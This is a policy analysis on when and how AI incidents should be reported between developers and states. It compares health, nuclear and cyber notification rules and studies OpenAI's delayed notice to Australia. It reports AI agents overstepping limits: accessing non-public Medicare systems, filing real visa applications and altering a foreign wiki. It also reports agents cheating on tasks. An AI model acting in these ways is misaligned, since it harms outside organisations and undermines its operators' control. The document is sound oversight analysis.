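The most direct attempt to test triggers for AI comes from Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*. They designed a framework for deciding when an incident needs an international response, drawing on rules from health, finance, nuclear safety and other fields. It has eight criteria, which assessors apply in order:

1. *AI causation.* Was AI a cause of the incident, and how confident are the assessors?
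2. *Scope.* Do existing rules exclude the field, as they often do for military uses?
3. *Immediate escalation.* Did a model help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, did its weights leave the developer's systems without permission, or did the developer lose control of it?
4. *Pattern.* Does the incident share a root cause with earlier ones within a set period? If so, assessors judge them as a group.
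5. *Harm.* Has a recognised type of harm occurred, and does it reach level 4 (severe) or 5 (catastrophic) on a five-level scale?
6. *Spread.* Does containing the incident require international coordination?
7. *Irreversible harm.* Does permanent damage in one country have effects in others?
8. *Near miss.* Did a narrowly averted incident reveal a failure that affects other systems or countries?

An incident goes to international coordination ("escalate") if it meets the third criterion, even if no one has been harmed, or if severe harm spreads across borders. Lesser incidents that serve as a warning to others lead to an "alert", which means sharing information or offering support. Assessors discard the rest. The team then applied the framework to ten incidents.

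| Incident | Outcome | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Hackers linked to China used Anthropic's Claude Code for espionage against critical infrastructure in several countries | Escalate | Immediate escalation |
| Thousands of people used the Grok model to make sexualised fake images, some of them of minors | Escalate | Severity, once grouped |
| Researchers found an exposed database at Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, with 1.5 million access tokens | Alert | Near miss |
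| About 500,000 ChatGPT users a week showed risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts | Escalate | Severity, once grouped |
| A coding agent publicly attacked a volunteer who had rejected its contribution to a software project | Alert | Warning sign without severe harm |
| Indian authorities stopped an alleged plot to use the poison ricin | Discard | No confirmed role for AI |
| Israel's military reportedly used AI to identify targets | Discard | Military exclusion |
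| OpenAI allegedly did not alert the authorities to violent chats by a user who later carried out a school shooting | Discard | AI did not cause the attack |
| Russian military intelligence funded campaigns of AI-generated fake news | Escalate | Pattern, spread and irreversibility |
| A network of over 280 websites linked to the same service planted propaganda in AI training data | Escalate | Pattern, spread and irreversibility |

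The framework's developers tested it on only ten cases, which they chose and judged themselves. Gomez and colleagues acknowledge that the sample cannot represent every risk and that other assessors might decide differently. The two Russian cases overlap, since they share an entry in the public database of AI incidents. All three discarded cases failed on causation or scope, and none was discarded for being too minor. The exercise therefore does not test for false alarms, which were the main weakness when Edelstein and colleagues tested the WHO criteria on 175 events.

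Some of the outcomes are also hard to reconcile with the framework's rules. The paper says the severity criterion caught the fake images and the psychological harm, but it also reports that neither reached level 4 in any single category of harm, and that the framework cannot combine several level 3 scores. Under those rules, neither case should have passed. The framework also excluded the ricin plot, a suspected attack with a biological toxin, because AI's role was unconfirmed, whereas Annex 2 of the health regulations treats an unknown cause as a reason to notify.

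The comparison with existing law is more useful than the scores. Gomez and colleagues identify four patterns in the design of the EU AI Act and SB 53 that lead them to miss incidents:

- They require confirmed harm even for risks where a warning has to come earlier.
- They assess each incident alone and so miss harm that accumulates.
- They use legal thresholds that nobody can test in practice.
- They treat continuing harm as if it were a series of separate events.

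The third pattern is clearest in the EU clause on fundamental rights. To apply the clause, a developer would have to list every relevant EU law, decide what violates each one, and find signs of a violation in its own data. SB 53 has the opposite problem, because its thresholds are clear but very high. A cyber breach that affects 10,000 people and causes documented psychological harm would fall below both the casualty and the damage thresholds.

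### Waiting for harm

A trigger based on harm has advantages. Officials can usually verify a death or a power cut, and companies don't have to report every odd thing a model does. But the developer often sees the dangerous event and never the harm. If a thief copies a model's weights, the developer's logs may show the copying, while any misuse takes place on the thief's own computers. Under SB 53, the theft becomes reportable only when somebody is hurt, and the developer may never learn of the injury.

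Gomez and colleagues would drop the requirement of harm when there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and nobody can see both the source of the risk and its results. Arnold and Llerena object to the existing triggers on more practical grounds. Investigators learn only after a report whether a model deceived its developer or whether an event shows a higher risk of catastrophe, so the law should not make reporting conditional on these findings.

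The definition of a control incident in the American guidance avoids this, since a company can usually tell fairly soon whether an agent did something nobody had asked for. But the guidance leaves out actions directed by an attacker, so it would not cover the espionage with Claude Code. That omission makes sense in guidance about containing one's own agents, but it would leave a large gap in an agreement between states, because the country under attack needs the warning regardless of who gave the instructions.

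The threshold could also extend to near misses. Gomez and colleagues found no binding AI rules that required companies to report them as of April 2026, and GovAI wants rules that do. The American guidance defines a near miss as an event that created a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident. Near misses reveal weak safeguards before anyone gets hurt. But "reasonably foreseeable" can cover a great deal, and a company with good monitoring will find more near misses than a careless one. A narrower rule could cover only cases in which a safeguard failed and something else, such as luck or an alert employee, prevented the incident.

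The Hugging Face breach makes it hard to defend excluding incidents during training, testing and internal use from notification duties. Developers' internal models are often more capable than their public ones, as Arnold and Llerena note, and they may run with fewer safeguards. One reasonable objection is that good testers try to make models misbehave, and a duty to report every success would discourage them. A rule can address this by exempting misbehaviour that a test was designed to provoke, as long as its effects stay inside the test environment.

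### Small harms and continuing harms

At the peak of the Grok episode, users produced about 6,700 non-consensual images an hour. Gomez and colleagues suggest that a single image might score 2 or 3 on their scale, while millions together reach 4 or 5. A rule applied to each image separately would never require a report. DORA already requires banks to count small failures with the same root cause together, and an AI rule could do the same.

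It would be harder to apply to AI, though. A bank can usually trace repeated failures to one faulty program, but the common cause of AI incidents may be a technical flaw, an ability that many models share, or the setting in which people use them. The incidents may also be spread over several companies that don't see one another's data. Tech Policy Press' *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multiagent AI Incidents* makes a related criticism of the EU's draft guidance, saying it assumes that one system causes one failure, although some serious risks come from several systems interacting.

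Adding up incidents still doesn't help when harm is continuous. By OpenAI's figures, 500,000 of its users a week, about 0.07 per cent, showed signs of a mental health crisis. If a rule counted this as a reportable incident, the company would always be above the threshold and its notices would soon be uninformative, but otherwise the harm would never have to be reported. Gomez and colleagues propose borrowing the idea of a tolerance from finance, where firms monitor their fraud losses and escalate when these exceed an agreed level. An abnormal change in the rate, severity or distribution of the harm would then trigger notification.

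With a tolerance of 0.09 per cent, for example, OpenAI would have to report once roughly 140,000 more people a week showed these signs. But if the number of users doubled and the rate stayed the same, twice as many people would be affected without triggering a report, so a rule should probably track both the rate and the number of people.

Setting tolerances will take time, because companies would first have to agree on what to count. OpenAI measures risk factors for psychosis, mania and suicidal thoughts, while Anthropic has looked for conversations that could seriously weaken a person's control over their own beliefs and decisions, and found them in fewer than 1 in 1,000 interactions. Tolerances also require continuous data, and both companies have published only occasional studies. Setting a baseline also means treating the existing level of harm as normal, which is a political decision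 that developers would otherwise make for themselves.

### The objection of over-reporting

Each of these extensions produces more notices, and the people who read them may stop paying attention. The Commission's draft guidance on Article 73 addresses this reporting fatigue and would count infringements of fundamental rights only if they are large-scale, according to A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents* (2025).

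The concern is stronger for AI than for disease outbreaks because agents misbehave often. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found that agents "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tasks. Suppose a developer runs a million agent tasks a week and an agent tries to get round a restriction in one of every thousand. A duty to report every attempt would produce 1,000 notices a week from that developer alone. If only one attempt in 500 affects a system outside the company, a duty to report only those attempts would produce two notices a week.

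Arnold and Llerena offer several other replies. The state laws require little more than a date and a short summary, so they can cover more events, while lawmakers keep the narrow definitions for reports that take more work. A company dealing with an urgent incident could send a brief notice first and the details later. Companies could combine and anonymise less urgent events in periodic reports. Regulators could also remove a type of event from the list once they understand it well.

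These replies address the burden on companies better than the burden on readers, who still have to find the important item in a long periodic report. They also depend on regulators having the staff and legal power to revise the rules. Still, AI regulators are far from receiving too many notices. Fischer and Presta found no breakout that had clearly met the American states' definition, so under those laws companies have largely decided what officials learn.

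### Dangerous discoveries

A developer may also learn something dangerous when nothing has gone wrong. In late 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI told the US government that they had found weaknesses in cryptography, the mathematics that protects bank transfers and private messages. They say the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public. The New York Times reported that the National Security Agency (NSA) had asked both companies to pause this research and limit further work to a small team coordinating with the agency, according to Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research* (2026). The companies' *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026) does not announce a pause. The companies said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks.

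None of the definitions in the table covers these findings, because no system malfunctioned, no agent exceeded its instructions and nobody suffered harm. Arnold and Llerena would base reporting on whatever is most likely to change the public's or the government's understanding of the risks, including unexpected signs of advanced abilities in biology or cyber security. The findings would clearly qualify under that test, but "unexpected" is a vague term for a legal duty. Ortega's proposal that developers record their safety claims in advance would make it more precise. For example, a developer that had claimed its model could not find new weaknesses in widely used encryption would have to report the first one the model found.

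Discoveries need different handling from incidents because the notice itself can do damage. A reader can do little with a report that an agent filled in the wrong form, but can use an explanation of how to break a code. Rivals can learn where to look even from a bare statement that a method is weak. A government that receives the notice may also want to keep the discovery secret. The NSA protects American systems but also breaks foreign codes, so it has a reason not to tell other countries about a weakness.

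Keeping discoveries secret also carries risks. In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026), the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argues for careful disclosure but against slowing the research, because nobody can assume that discoveries will stay in one country or a few laboratories. An agreement between states could handle discoveries separately and in stages. The first notice would go only to those who can repair the weakness, other governments would learn which products to update, and the technical details would follow after the repair. States that distrust one another would probably accept less, perhaps only a promise to warn each other of weaknesses that threaten everyone's hospitals or banks.

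### A sample trigger clause

The following illustrative clause is for an agreement between states. It covers incidents, leaves discoveries to a separate procedure, and omits continuing harms, which have no agreed baseline yet.

1. A developer shall notify its government when it has reasonable grounds to believe that one of these events has occurred in training, testing, internal use or public use:
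   - (a) without instruction, an AI system entered, altered or sent false information to a system or organisation outside its operator's control;
   - (b) an AI system continued to act after its operator tried to stop it;
   - (c) someone took the weights of a frontier model without permission, or the model copied them out itself;
   - (d) a frontier model gave substantial help to an attack on critical infrastructure, or to an attempt to make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
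   - (e) one of these events nearly occurred after a safeguard against it had failed.
2. Events within six months that share a root cause count as one event.
3. The duty applies whether or not the event caused harm. It does not apply to behaviour that a test was designed to provoke and that had no effect outside the test environment.
4. The government shall promptly notify any other state in which the event had or may have effects. It shall describe all other events to the parties in a quarterly summary.

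The Hugging Face breach clearly falls under paragraph 1(a), with no need to argue about deception or catastrophe. Two less dramatic cases are a better test of the threshold.

One is an episode that Anthropic disclosed in October 2026 and Hoefer recounts. A model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it there. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August, none of which the department processed. Paragraph 1(a) applies because the model sent false information to an outside organisation without instruction. If all 20 applications had the same cause and fell within six months, Anthropic would owe the government one notice. Nothing suggests an effect abroad, so other states would read about it in the quarterly summary. That seems about right, since any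 developer that tests agents on copies of websites could have the same problem, but foreign officials don't need to hear about it urgently.

In the other case, the German wiki, OpenAI's agents altered a website outside the company's control, so paragraph 1(a) applies again, and paragraph 3 makes the lack of harm irrelevant. Because the effects were in Germany, the US government would have to notify Germany promptly. Thousands of agents had allegedly ignored their instructions and were exchanging messages on a foreign website, and German officials could not have known at that stage that the agents would do nothing worse. Some officials would still call the notification a waste of their time because nobody was using the wiki, but a false alarm of this kind would take a German official only a few hours to handle.

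## Sending the notice: contact points, deadlines and content

Under the sample clause, a developer whose agent had entered a foreign computer system would tell its own government, which would then tell the affected country. Warnings about accidents usually follow two steps like these. The operator, such as a power plant or an AI company, notifies a national authority. That authority then notifies other governments, often through an international body.

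AI laws so far cover mainly the first link, from developers to bodies such as the EU's AI Office or California's Office of Emergency Services. A company can also bypass both links and write directly to the owner of the system its agent entered. This can be the fastest way to get a weakness fixed, but the company has to find the right address, and the owner may not realise that the news matters to anyone else. OpenAI wrote directly to an Australian agency in September 2026 and ran into both problems.

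A notice can be delayed at every office it passes through. Suppose it has to pass through three, and each has an 80 per cent chance of reading it promptly. The chance of no delay is 0.8³, or about 51 per cent. If every sender writes to two contacts instead of one, the chance at each step rises to 96 per cent and the overall chance to about 88 per cent. Real contacts are not fully independent, since one public holiday can empty both offices, but adding a second addressee takes almost no extra effort.

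### Health: one office in each country

The health regulations require each country to have a National IHR Focal Point, an office that WHO can reach at any time. The focal point sends urgent messages to WHO, gathers information from ministries and health services, and distributes what WHO sends back. WHO has its own contact points to receive the messages.

National authorities have 48 hours to assess a report of an urgent event, then 24 hours to notify WHO if the event meets the Annex 2 test. They can therefore take up to three days to notify WHO after receiving the report. Local health workers must report upwards immediately, but the 48 hours start only when the national authorities hear of the event. If a district hospital takes three weeks to recognise an unusual disease, the country can meet both deadlines and still notify WHO almost a month after the first patient fell ill.

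After the first notice, the country must keep sending WHO laboratory results, case and death counts, the conditions that affect the spread and the measures it has taken. It must also report any difficulties and the help it needs. WHO shares notices with other focal points through a secure website and normally does not make them public at first. A government that is unsure whether an event qualifies can consult WHO in confidence without formally notifying.

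Countries must also tell WHO within 24 hours of finding evidence of a risk outside their own territory, for example when an infected traveller arrives. An AI agreement would need a similar rule, because a country under attack by an AI agent may notice the agent before its developer does.

### Nuclear accidents: notify first, explain later

The IAEA runs an Incident and Emergency Centre in Vienna that states can reach day and night. The notification treaty requires each party to name a contact point that is always available. To report an accident, the contact point fills in a form on a secure website, the Unified System for Information Exchange in Incidents and Emergencies (USIE). The centre checks with the sender that the message is genuine, then passes it to the other states. The check takes a little time, but it guards against forged or mistaken alarms, which could start an evacuation.

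The treaty requires a state to notify "forthwith" that an accident has happened, and to give its nature, time and place. The state must then promptly supply the data listed in Article 5, from the assumed cause to the weather and the expected behaviour of the release. Article 5 requires these data only "as then available", with further information at intervals as the emergency develops. A government therefore can't justify silence by saying it doesn't yet know how much radioactivity has escaped.

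"Forthwith" sets no number of hours. At Krško, the EU recorded the alert an hour and 42 minutes after the plant declared an unusual event, while many numerical deadlines would have allowed a day. But without a number, it is hard to prove that a slow government broke the rule. Ortega's proposal for AI combines the two approaches by requiring a developer to report an incident to a government agency at once, and no later than 24 hours after discovering it. The agency could then coordinate emergency containment. The proposal covers only models that a company has released to the public, so it would not have applied to the Hugging Face breach or the one in Australia.

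### Cyber security: reports in stages

The EU's NIS2 directive, a 2022 law on the security of essential services such as energy, health care and cloud computing, divides the report on a significant incident into stages:

1. *Early warning, within 24 hours of becoming aware of the incident.* The organisation states whether it suspects a malicious act and whether other countries could be affected.
2. *Fuller notice, within 72 hours of becoming aware.* It updates the warning and adds a first assessment of the severity and impact, with technical traces of the attack if it has any.
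3. *Final report, within a month of the fuller notice.* This covers the likely root cause, the countermeasures and any effects across borders. If the incident is still going on, the organisation sends a progress report and completes the final one within a month of dealing with the incident.

Authorities can also ask for an intermediate report. The national response team should answer an early warning within 24 hours where possible, and give advice if the organisation asks for it. When an incident concerns two or more member states, the authorities must inform the other states concerned without undue delay. NIS2 therefore covers both reporting between organisations and authorities and notification between states, though only inside the EU, where states already share courts and institutions.

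The UN's global directory of cyber contact points provides addresses for the second link, but participation is voluntary and there is no duty to use the addresses. A state can name both a diplomatic and a technical contact, which makes sense because a technician can trace an attack but cannot assure another government that it was not deliberate. UN staff run periodic communication checks, called ping tests, to see whether the contacts respond. A reply shows that the address works and that somebody reads the messages, but not that this person knows what to do with a warning or is allowed to wake a minister. Vanuatu has made a similar complaint, that the contact points lack procedures.

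### How well contact points work

The best evidence comes from health. The survey of national focal points published in 2021 was sent to all 196 countries in late 2019, just before COVID-19, and 121 offices answered at least in part. Most knew how to notify WHO and thought they had the expertise to do so. Their main problems were inside their own governments. Other ministries withheld information or did not cooperate, communication systems were poor, and some offices lacked the authority to report a potential emergency. Many also worried about what WHO would do with the information.

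The response rates are a rough check on whether the offices can be reached. In the 2019 survey, 62 per cent replied, and in the earlier test with ten fictitious events, 142 of 193 did, or 74 per cent. These figures probably understate how many offices would respond in an emergency, because an official may ignore a questionnaire and still answer an alarm. But the offices that did not reply may well be the weakest, in which case the surveys make the system look better than it is.

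The focal points' lack of authority matters most for AI. A focal point that needs a minister's approval for each notice cannot reliably meet a 24-hour deadline, and approval will take longest when the news is embarrassing. The 2024 amendments to the International Health Regulations (IHR) require countries to name a National IHR Authority to coordinate how they apply the rules. This may give the focal points more authority, but it could also add another office that has to approve each notice.

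An AI agreement could instead let the contact point send a short first notice by default, unless a named senior official stops it within a few hours. That official would have to record a decision to withhold the notice, whereas under an approval rule a notice can go unsent because no one acts on it. Governments would object that a junior official might alarm a rival unnecessarily. Limiting the first notice to a fixed set of plain facts, with no statement about blame, would reduce this risk.

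### Why the first notice should be incomplete

A complete report is more useful than a partial one, but it takes weeks to prepare, and the delay can add to the harm. Suppose an AI agent has exposed a weakness in a public agency's website, and each day there is a 1 per cent chance that a criminal finds it. If the developer warns the agency after one day, the chance that a criminal finds the weakness before the warning is 1 per cent. If the developer investigates for 29 days first, the chance is 1 − 0.99²⁹, or about 25 per cent. The agency may also delete its access records after a fixed period, so a late notice can arrive after the evidence is gone.

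The developer often cannot complete the report alone. OpenAI's agents also retrieved data from a reporting system of Victoria's health department. According to the company's statement, relayed in *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026), it was unclear how much of this information should have been accessible, because that depended on the agency's own policies. OpenAI could not have settled the question through its own investigation, but it might have done so by phoning the agency.

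Early notices will contain mistakes. Japan's regulator had to raise its first rating of the Fukushima accident, and a developer may similarly report one affected website at first and later find ten. Recipients can cope with this if the form separates what the sender has confirmed from what it suspects or does not know. A sender may also treat the short first notice as sufficient, so that notice should state when the next one will come.

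Staged reporting creates more paperwork for people who are trying to contain an incident. But a short form that one person can fill in from memory takes perhaps half an hour, and that small burden is better than weeks of delay. NIS2's early warning requires an organisation to judge little more than whether the incident looks malicious and whether it could cross a border.

### A model first notice for an AI incident

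The suggested form below combines elements of the nuclear and cyber rules. A developer would send it within 24 hours of having reasonable grounds to believe that a notifiable event had occurred, and would telephone at once if the event was still going on. The government would forward the same form to the affected states, so nobody would have to rewrite it.

| Field | First notice, within hours | Later reports |
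|---|---|---|
| Status | Real event, exercise or correction; reference number; time of sending | Updates under the same number |
| Sender | Organisation; name and telephone number of someone on duty who can answer questions | Technical and legal contacts |
| Type of event | The trigger that applies, such as unauthorised entry to an outside system by an agent | Any change of category |
| Time | When the event began, if known; when the sender noticed it; whether it is continuing | Full timeline |
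| Places affected | Organisations and countries identified so far | Complete list, after a search for similar events |
| AI system | Developer; whether the model is internal or public; whether copies are running elsewhere | Model version, its task and the safeguards in use |
| Effects | What the system is known to have read, changed or taken, with each item marked confirmed, suspected or unknown | Findings checked against the affected organisation's records |
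| Cause | A suspicion, or "unknown" | Root cause |
| Containment | Whether the operator has stopped the system, and how it knows | Repairs and tests of the repairs |
| Requested action | What the recipient should do now, such as preserving records or taking a service offline | Technical details, sent only to those who need them for repairs |
| Distribution | Who else has received the notice; who may see it | Wider release after repairs |
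| Next update | Date and time | Final report within a month, or a progress report |

The first field is meant to prevent a repeat of the mistake at Krško, where a form marked as an exercise left governments unsure whether the leak was real. The sixth field matters more for AI than for a reactor, because a reactor stays in one place, while a developer may be running thousands of copies of the same model. A foreign government will want to know whether the agent that entered a statistics website could enter a hospital's systems an hour later.

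The form leaves out how an agent got in. The people who repair the system need that information, but any other reader could use it to attack similar systems that are still unrepaired. The form also leaves out a severity rating, because the sender would have to guess at consequences that only the recipient can see.

### OpenAI's notice to Australia

In June 2026 OpenAI was training and testing an experimental model for internal use, without the full safeguards of its public products. One task was to find government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria. OpenAI says the model had difficulty finding the figure and took actions the company had not authorised. The model gained access to non-public parts of the statistics service for Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached anyone's medical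 records.

In November, Australia's government tabled in parliament almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about the breach. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) sets out the sequence in Australian time. The agent entered the portal between about 4 and 5 am on 19 June, which was still 18 June in the United States. OpenAI's security team had recorded the event internally by 12 August. At 2:42 am on 10 September, the company emailed an inbox that Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, uses for security tips from the public. Staff first looked at the email at 2:12 pm on 11 September.

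The agency's security team checked the tip over the following days and confirmed the weakness on 15 September. It informed the Australian Signals Directorate, the government's cyber intelligence agency, the same day, according to a Guardian timeline relayed in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026). The prime minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the breach nine days after the email. Services Australia first asked OpenAI for details on 22 September.

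| Interval | Length | What would have shortened it |
|---|---|---|
| Access to internal record | Up to 54 days | Monitoring of agents during training and testing |
| Internal record to email | At least 29 days | A fixed deadline for a partial first notice |
| Email to first reading | 35 hours 30 minutes | A contact point staffed day and night |
| First reading to confirmation and notice to the signals directorate | 4 days | A rule to forward the notice before checking it |
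| Email to the prime minister's office and national coordinators | 9 days | A list of offices that receive every AI notice automatically |
| Email to the agency's first questions to OpenAI | 12 days | A deadline for acknowledging the notice |

The last four intervals overlap, but the first two and the nine days follow one another and add up to 92 days. Of these, 83 passed before OpenAI sent anything. (Press reports usually give 84, because they count from the American date of the breach to the Australian date of the email.)

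#### Before the email

The longest delay, of up to 54 days, falls outside any notification duty, because deadlines start when the developer knows of an incident or has good reason to suspect one. OpenAI found the breach only because it searched its old training and test records after the Hugging Face incident. Without that incident, it might have searched much later or not at all. Services Australia had not noticed the agent, and OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed at a parliamentary hearing that the breach might never have come to light without OpenAI's email.

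A deadline would have shortened the 29-day delay that followed. If OpenAI had been required to give notice within 24 hours of its internal record, Services Australia would have heard by 13 August, 28 days earlier. With a 72-hour limit, it would have heard 26 days earlier, and with a 15-day limit, as in California, 14 days earlier. But the deadline would also have needed a suitable trigger. The harm-based definitions in the American state laws would not have applied, because no one was hurt.

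In Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026), Kwon said the company had waited because it wanted to understand more of the facts before speaking to those affected, but had since learned that "it is better to inform even with partial information". The explanation is believable, since its investigators were working through records of billions of agent runs. But the extra weeks did not produce a reliable account. In the September email, OpenAI wrote that it had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, such as passwords and keys. The public statement of 28 September, which Gibson relays, lists credentials among the things the model retrieved. An agency that relied on the email might have left exposed credentials in use.

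The weakness also still existed in mid-September. OpenAI knew about it for about a month while the agency did not, and anyone else who found it in that time could have used it.

#### After the email

OpenAI sent the email during the working morning in California, when most Australians were asleep. Services Australia has a security centre that is staffed around the clock, but messages to the public inbox did not go straight there. Staff checked that inbox once a day. A daily check at a fixed hour would have caught the email within 24 hours, so the check on 10 September either missed it or did not happen. An urgent telephone number for AI developers would have been enough to get the notice to the night shift.

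The content of the email also slowed things down. OpenAI presented the matter as a "security vulnerability". Security teams receive many such tips, and they normally check whether the weakness is real, repair it and close the case. This case was unusual because an AI agent had already used the weakness without instruction. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* concludes that uncertainty about whether the incident was new kept officials from considering its wider implications early. The government's procedures were well designed for malicious attacks but not for events like this. A form that stated the type of event in its first lines would have made the agent's role harder to overlook.

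Services Australia was right to check the tip before treating it as fact, but it could have passed on the unverified notice while checking. Instead, it did one after the other, with a weekend in between. The national audit office, ANAO, had rated the agency's arrangements for managing cyber incidents only "partly effective", so some of the delay may reflect general weaknesses rather than the novelty of AI.

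Informal contact did not fill the gap. Richard Marles, then acting prime minister, met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in September and said afterwards that Altman had not mentioned the breach. Altman may not have known that the email had gone unanswered. In any case, warnings passed on through meetings between leaders depend on what the leaders remember or find convenient to raise.

With a 24-hour deadline, a staffed contact point and a distribution list, the senior offices could have known of the breach by about 13 August instead of 19 September. That is 37 days earlier, but still 55 days after the agent entered the portal. Better notification rules would have removed most of the delay that people could control once OpenAI knew of the breach, but they would not have helped OpenAI discover it sooner.

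#### The apology and the response

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public in late September. *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'* (Kobie, 2026) reports that he complained to Altman about the company's delay and called the way it gave notice unacceptable. OpenAI apologised in a statement, *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), which acknowledged both the unauthorised access and the poor handling of it. Kwon repeated the apology in person at the hearing in Sydney on 6 October. *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (Pearlman, 2026) reports that the company promised to notify affected parties immediately, send regular updates and review its agents' tests back to November 2025.

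Anthropic's head of safeguards, Dave Orr, told the same hearing that Anthropic would have notified the government "within a matter of days or sooner" if it had found a breach of an Australian government system. It had found none, so this claim was untested. Both companies said they would welcome mandatory reporting.

The Australian government's review found the timing and method of OpenAI's notice inadequate. It recommended that the government consider requiring reports of misaligned behaviour as well as cyber incidents, by fixed deadlines. The government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations on 10 November, but they set no reporting rule or start date, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026). Australia also plans to create an AI safety regulator and require AI companies to report hacks (Stanciuc, *Australia plans AI safety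 regulator after OpenAI agent breach*, 2026). Legislation is due in 2027.

A national law of this kind links foreign developers directly to the Australian government. It would have been useful in this case, but such laws become unwieldy when many countries adopt them. By October OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents with its agents. If these organisations were spread over 30 countries with 30 different forms and deadlines, the company's staff would spend the first day working out which rules applied. With a common form and one contact point per country, they could send the same notice to every contact point within the hour.

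Countries also differ in how much attention they can get from AI companies. Australia is a wealthy market where these companies want to build data centres, and its parliament could get a senior executive to fly in and apologise. A small state such as Vanuatu has less leverage over a company in California, and may not have a security team that reads its public inbox every day. Such a state would depend much more on the second link, in which the developer's own government has a duty to pass on the warning and confirm that someone has received it.

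## Getting states and companies to report when it costs them

A staffed contact point and a short form help only if governments and companies are willing to use them. A government that announces an outbreak can lose tourists and export orders within days, and a company that admits its agent broke into somebody's computers can face lawsuits, new rules and bad press. Both can avoid these consequences by staying silent, as long as nobody else finds out.

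### A model of the decision

The following model is an illustration with invented numbers. Reporting costs L, the losses that follow once others know of the event. It also brings help worth A, such as foreign doctors or technical advice. If the state or company conceals the event, others discover it with probability q. The concealer then suffers L anyway, plus a penalty K. Reporting is therefore worth A − L, while concealment is worth −q(L + K) on average, and reporting pays when

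A + qK > (1 − q)L

Equivalently, q must exceed (L − A) ÷ (L + K). With L = 100, A = 10 and K = 50, the chance of discovery must be above 90 ÷ 150, or 0.6.

| Situation | L | A | K | Reporting pays if q exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting values | 100 | 10 | 50 | 0.60 |
| No penalty | 100 | 10 | 0 | 0.90 |
| Penalty doubled | 100 | 10 | 100 | 0.45 |
| Penalty quadrupled | 100 | 10 | 200 | 0.30 |
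| More help | 100 | 40 | 50 | 0.40 |
| Losses halved for everyone | 50 | 10 | 50 | 0.40 |
| Losses halved only for those who report | 50 if reported, 100 if discovered | 10 | 50 | 0.27 |

Halving the losses works much better if only those who report benefit, because anyone who conceals an incident still risks the full amount. A court or regulator can treat those who report differently from those who conceal, but tourists who cancel their holidays usually don't make that distinction.

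Real officials don't know these numbers, and they may hope the event will come to nothing. The decision-maker's own losses may also differ from the country's. A provincial health chief can lose a job this week over an outbreak that would do the country far more harm next month. The model also assumes that the decision-maker knows what has happened, which is the main dispute in several cases below.

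### Chernobyl and the ruthenium cloud

The reactor at Chernobyl exploded early on Saturday, 26 April 1986. Just before 7 am on the Monday, a radiation monitor sounded an alarm at the Forsmark nuclear plant in Sweden, according to the Kyiv Post. The staff suspected their own reactor. The Swedish National Institute of Radiation Protection's *Chernobyl* (1986) records that the institute heard of the readings at around 10 am. By about 1 pm, Swedish defence researchers had worked out from the mix of radioactive substances that a reactor had had an accident, and from the winds that the air had come from the Soviet Union. Their five candidate sites included Chernobyl, although suspicion first fell on the Ignalina plant in Lithuania, as Jensen and Lindhe recall in *Monitoring the fallout*. When Sweden's embassy in Moscow asked the Soviet authorities about an accident, they denied it, but they announced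 it that evening.

Sweden therefore took about six hours from the first alarm to identify the region, using air samplers it had built to detect nuclear tests. Some of its automatic stations had registered a rise in radiation on Sunday, but the institute didn't start collecting their data systematically until Monday morning, so Sweden could have identified the region faster.

The Soviet leadership may have decided to disclose the Chernobyl accident before it heard of the Swedish radiation readings, which many people believe forced Moscow to speak. Nobody mentioned Sweden when the leaders met on the Monday after the explosion, according to the minutes in the National Security Archive's *Extraordinary Session of the CC CPSU Politburo* (1986). Mikhail Gorbachev wanted a statement quickly, and several others agreed. Anatoly Dobrynin, a former ambassador to Washington, remarked that the Americans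 would notice the explosion and the cloud anyway. At least one of them therefore already took discovery for granted, and concealment gains nothing when discovery is almost certain. By the time of the meeting, however, the cloud had reached Sweden, and a warning had lost much of its value.

The reason for the delay is also disputed. The Los Angeles Times' *2 Pacts Approved to Handle Nuclear Accidents* (1986) reports that Boris Shcherbina, who led the Soviet commission on the accident, said Moscow had not realised how large the accident was or that contamination would leave the country. The minutes partly support this. Nikolai Ryzhkov, the prime minister, told the meeting that Saturday's information had been fairly calm and that the situation looked worse once senior officials reached the site. But he also said that the cloud had reached Vilnius, several hundred kilometres away, on Sunday.

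The Soviet Union faced little penalty for its silence after the Chernobyl accident in 1986. West European governments put their losses at hundreds of millions of dollars, mostly in contaminated food. The Soviet Union refused to consider compensation, arguing that the food restrictions had been unnecessary and that no international mechanism existed for determining liability. It had helped draft the voluntary guidelines on reporting nuclear accidents that the IAEA published in 1984, but ignored them in 1986. When states adopted the notification treaty, Hans Blix, the agency's director general, said that guidelines were different from obligations. The treaty did create an obligation, but set no fine or other sanction for breaching it.

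The ruthenium-106 cloud of 2017 tested that treaty. Russian authorities denied that the Mayak plant was the source, although Russia's own weather service acknowledged in November that it had measured very high levels nearby. Detecting a release is easier than proving who caused it, and q in the formula depends on both. If neighbours are certain to notice a cloud but have only an even chance of tracing it convincingly, q is 0.5. The chemical evidence pointing to Mayak came years later and led to no sanction. With K at zero and the other starting values unchanged, reporting is the better choice only if q exceeds 0.9. The case doesn't prove that a government knowingly hid an accident, because the plant's operator may have kept it from the authorities.

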